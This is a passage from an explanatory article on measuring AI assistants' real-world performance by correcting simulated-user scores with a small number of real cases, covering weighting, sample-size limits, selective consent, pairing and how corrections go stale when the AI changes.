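Here $\bar{Y}$ is the real score, $\bar{f}_N$ is the score on the 5,000 simulated patients, and $\bar{f}_n$ is the score on the 200 copies. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda=0$ uses only the real cases. The simulation helps estimate how hard the 200 real patients were. With the first simulator, the AI scored 79% on the copies and 80% on the other patients, which suggests that the real patients were slightly harder than usual, so the real score should go up a little.

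The best weight for the first simulator is about 0.54. It gives a score of 68.5% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is as precise as a score from about 260 real cases. For the second simulator, the best weight is 0.85, and the score is as precise as one from about 620 real cases.

### How much can simulation add?

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, with plenty of simulated cases and the best weight, the number of real cases needed falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between real and simulated results. Without simulation, the clinic would need 544 real patients for a standard error of 2 points. The first simulator, with an $R^2$ of 0.24, cuts that to about 410, and the second, with an $R^2$ of 0.70, cuts it to about 160.

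Running 50,000 simulations instead of 5,000 would hardly help. Without the weight, the second simulator's standard error would fall from 1.94 points to 1.85.

Adding more simulators may not help much either. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the results of opinion surveys and calculated how many random respondents would have been equally accurate. On older surveys, the best of sixteen models matched the accuracy of 23 respondents, and all sixteen together matched only 25, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Survey answers are simpler than conversations, but these shared errors are a good reason not to treat agreement between two simulators as confirmation.

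Real data helped the best model more than combining it with twelve other models did. On recent weekly polls, the best model alone was as informative as 31 respondents. Combining it with the others raised that number to 33, while showing it the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised it to 38.

The weighted method can make the estimate less accurate when real cases are scarce, because the tester has to estimate the weight from those same cases. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, if scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation must be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the method to help, which is 0.24 for 20 real cases and 0.07 for 200. They also found that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. One remedy is to choose the weight using half of the real cases, calculate the score on the other half, then swap the halves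 and average the two results.

This method cannot measure rare failures at such sample sizes. If a failure appears in neither the 200 real conversations nor their simulated copies, every difference is zero, and the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty from the real cases.

### Robots and AI judges

The closest real use of the method is in robotics. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot controllers on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photo, repeated the real trials in simulation, and added simulated trials with other objects. They tested whether one controller, trained to put a tomato on a plate, could handle other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real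 trials needed by more than 25%.

The rule of thumb suggests saving about half at that correlation. The researchers used the unweighted method and intervals guaranteed to hold for small samples, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. But when the researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. The simulated results distinguished the hard position from the easier ones but didn't predict which trials from the easier positions would fail. A patient simulator might help in a clinic with both simple and complicated cases, but be useless in one where nearly all cases are simple.

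The extra virtual objects came from an existing library, so the researchers had to assume they were like the real ones. If the virtual objects were easier to grasp, the result would be precise but too high. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes a similar combination of real and simulated trials for delicate robot tasks.

In language model evaluation, researchers have mostly used the method to correct an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers, rather than a simulated user. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the judge agreed with people 68% of the time. The paper then trained a classifier to filter the judge's answers by predicting which ones people would agree with. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings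 in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

These methods often reduce the number of human labels needed only modestly. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) evaluated five image classifiers and matched the precision that about 50% more labeled images would have given. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

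A clinic may also want an AI judge, because clinicians can't read 5,000 simulated conversations. If clinicians score the 200 real conversations and the judge scores all the simulated ones, the difference between the two sets of scores includes errors from both the judge and the simulator, so one correction can cover both.

### Who agrees to take part

The method treats consenting patients as a random sample of all patients. Suppose the first simulator overstates success by 11 points for patients who consent, but by 25 points for those who refuse, because they are more guarded with the assistant. If 60% consent, the average overstatement is 16.6 points. The true score is then about 63%, but the corrected score is still 69%. Recruiting 2,000 consenting patients would make this worse, because the 95% interval would shrink to about 67% to 71% and exclude the true score.

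In therapy, people who refuse to be recorded because of social anxiety may also talk to a chatbot differently from those who agree. In litigation, a company might let testers reuse its routine invoices but not its internal emails about the dispute, so the correction would reflect only how the AI does on invoices.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) found in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that standard versions of the method can give badly misleading intervals when people opt out selectively. Their alternative gives extra weight to participants who resemble the missing people, and also predicts the missing ratings. It works if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. But it requires data on the characteristics that matter, and a clinic may know a patient's age but not how much they distrust computers.

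*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) shows that correction with real cases can fail when people's willingness to respond depends on the answer being measured. In simulations of this problem, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time. Even when correction is possible, according to the paper, it requires a list of everyone invited and whether each person responded. Many studies keep records only of those who took part.

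A single correction may also not suit every group. Tigre and Souto cite a survey study by Krsteski and colleagues in which a correction for the whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5%. A clinic that wants to compare fluent English speakers with learners should calculate a separate correction for each group.

### What makes a fair pair

The clinic must build the 200 copies the same way as the other 5,000 simulated patients. Suppose it wrote the 5,000 from ordinary medical records but wrote the copies from transcripts of the real chats, which contain more detail. The copies would then behave more like the real patients than the other 5,000 do, and the correction would be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the predictions must be independent of the real data used to correct them.

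*PRISM-X* (2026) paired each human participant with a simulated twin, played by GPT-4o from the person's profile, and used two versions of the twin. In one, the twin read the person's real conversations with four models and ranked the models. In the other, the twin held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The second design is the right one for testing a chatbot, because simulated patients without a human counterpart have no real conversation to read.

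A tester could pair real court hearings with staged ones by having actors read the transcripts aloud. The transcripts would contain real hesitations and half-finished sentences, so the correction from these pairs wouldn't apply to the other staged hearings if their dialogue was invented.

Therapy sessions may also not be independent, because a clinic may record many sessions with a few clients. Suppose it has 200 sessions, ten from each of 20 clients, and the simulation's errors have a correlation of 0.3 between sessions with the same client. The 200 sessions then estimate the simulation's average error only about as precisely as 54 independent sessions would ($200/(1+9\times0.3)$).

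The 5,000 simulated patients must also have the same case mix as the real ones, or the tester must reweight them. As a rough check, the tester can compare the AI's score on the 5,000 with its score on the 200 copies. In the first example, these scores were 80% and 79%. A difference of more than about 6 points would be hard to explain by chance.

A tester can sometimes improve the pairing without recruiting anyone. A simulated patient may answer differently each time, so the clinic could run each copy ten times and average the results. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated trials, with slightly different object positions, for each real starting position.

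### When the AI changes

A correction applies only to the versions of the AI and the simulator used to estimate it. Suppose a vendor updates the intake assistant and its simulated score rises from 80% to 86%. Subtracting the old correction of 11 points gives an estimated real score of 75%. But if the update only helped with cooperative patients, the real score could still be 69%, and the right correction would now be 17 points.

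The correction can also go out of date even if the AI being tested stays the same. A company may update the language model used to simulate patients. Therapy clients may confide more in a chatbot after using it for months, and a court may replace its microphones or move hearings to video. Tigre and Souto recommend treating any validation as specific to a model version, set of instructions, population and time.

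A small check detects only large changes. With the second simulator, the correction would have to move by about 8 points for 50 new pairs to show the change clearly.

### A design for one clinic

The clinic should first write down what counts as success and fix the versions of the assistant, the simulator and any AI judge. It then needs a pilot of perhaps 50 real patients to estimate the correlation. If the correlation is low, it can use the pilot to improve the simulator.

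*AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user for testing search assistants, suggests that real data can make a simulator more accurate. With instructions alone, the simulator found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users had found none. Further training on real users removed this bias. But the clinic shouldn't use the same patients to improve the simulator and to calculate the correction, because the simulator would look more accurate on those patients than on others. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also warns that using all the human data for training leaves none for correction.

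For the main test, the clinic should invite patients at random instead of letting staff choose suitable ones. The consent form should name software testing as a purpose and say who will see the conversation and when the clinic will delete it. The clinic should count everyone it invites. If some patients refuse, it should note basic facts about them, such as age group and type of complaint, where its rules allow.

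Each patient who agrees then talks to the assistant under supervision. The patient's own clinician shouldn't see the chat before writing the notes, because the simulated copy is based on those notes. Someone who hasn't read the chat writes the copy, using the same template as for the other 5,000 simulated cases. The clinic then runs the copy on its own computers.

Two clinicians score the real conversation within, say, two weeks, and then the clinic deletes it. If the final diagnosis takes longer, the clinic needs to keep only the assistant's list of possible diagnoses until the diagnosis is known.

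The clinic needs to release only four results from the real patients, the counts at the top of the earlier table: success with both the patient and the copy, with the copy only, with the patient only, and with neither. An outside tester can use these to calculate the correction and its standard error without seeing any patient's record. The clinic should check any separate counts for small groups before releasing them.

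After a major update, the clinic has to recruit again because the earlier patients never talked to the new version. To make this easier, it could enroll a few consenting patients every week instead of 200 at once. Those patients would make the correction more precise until the next update, when the clinic would already have a way to recruit a new group.
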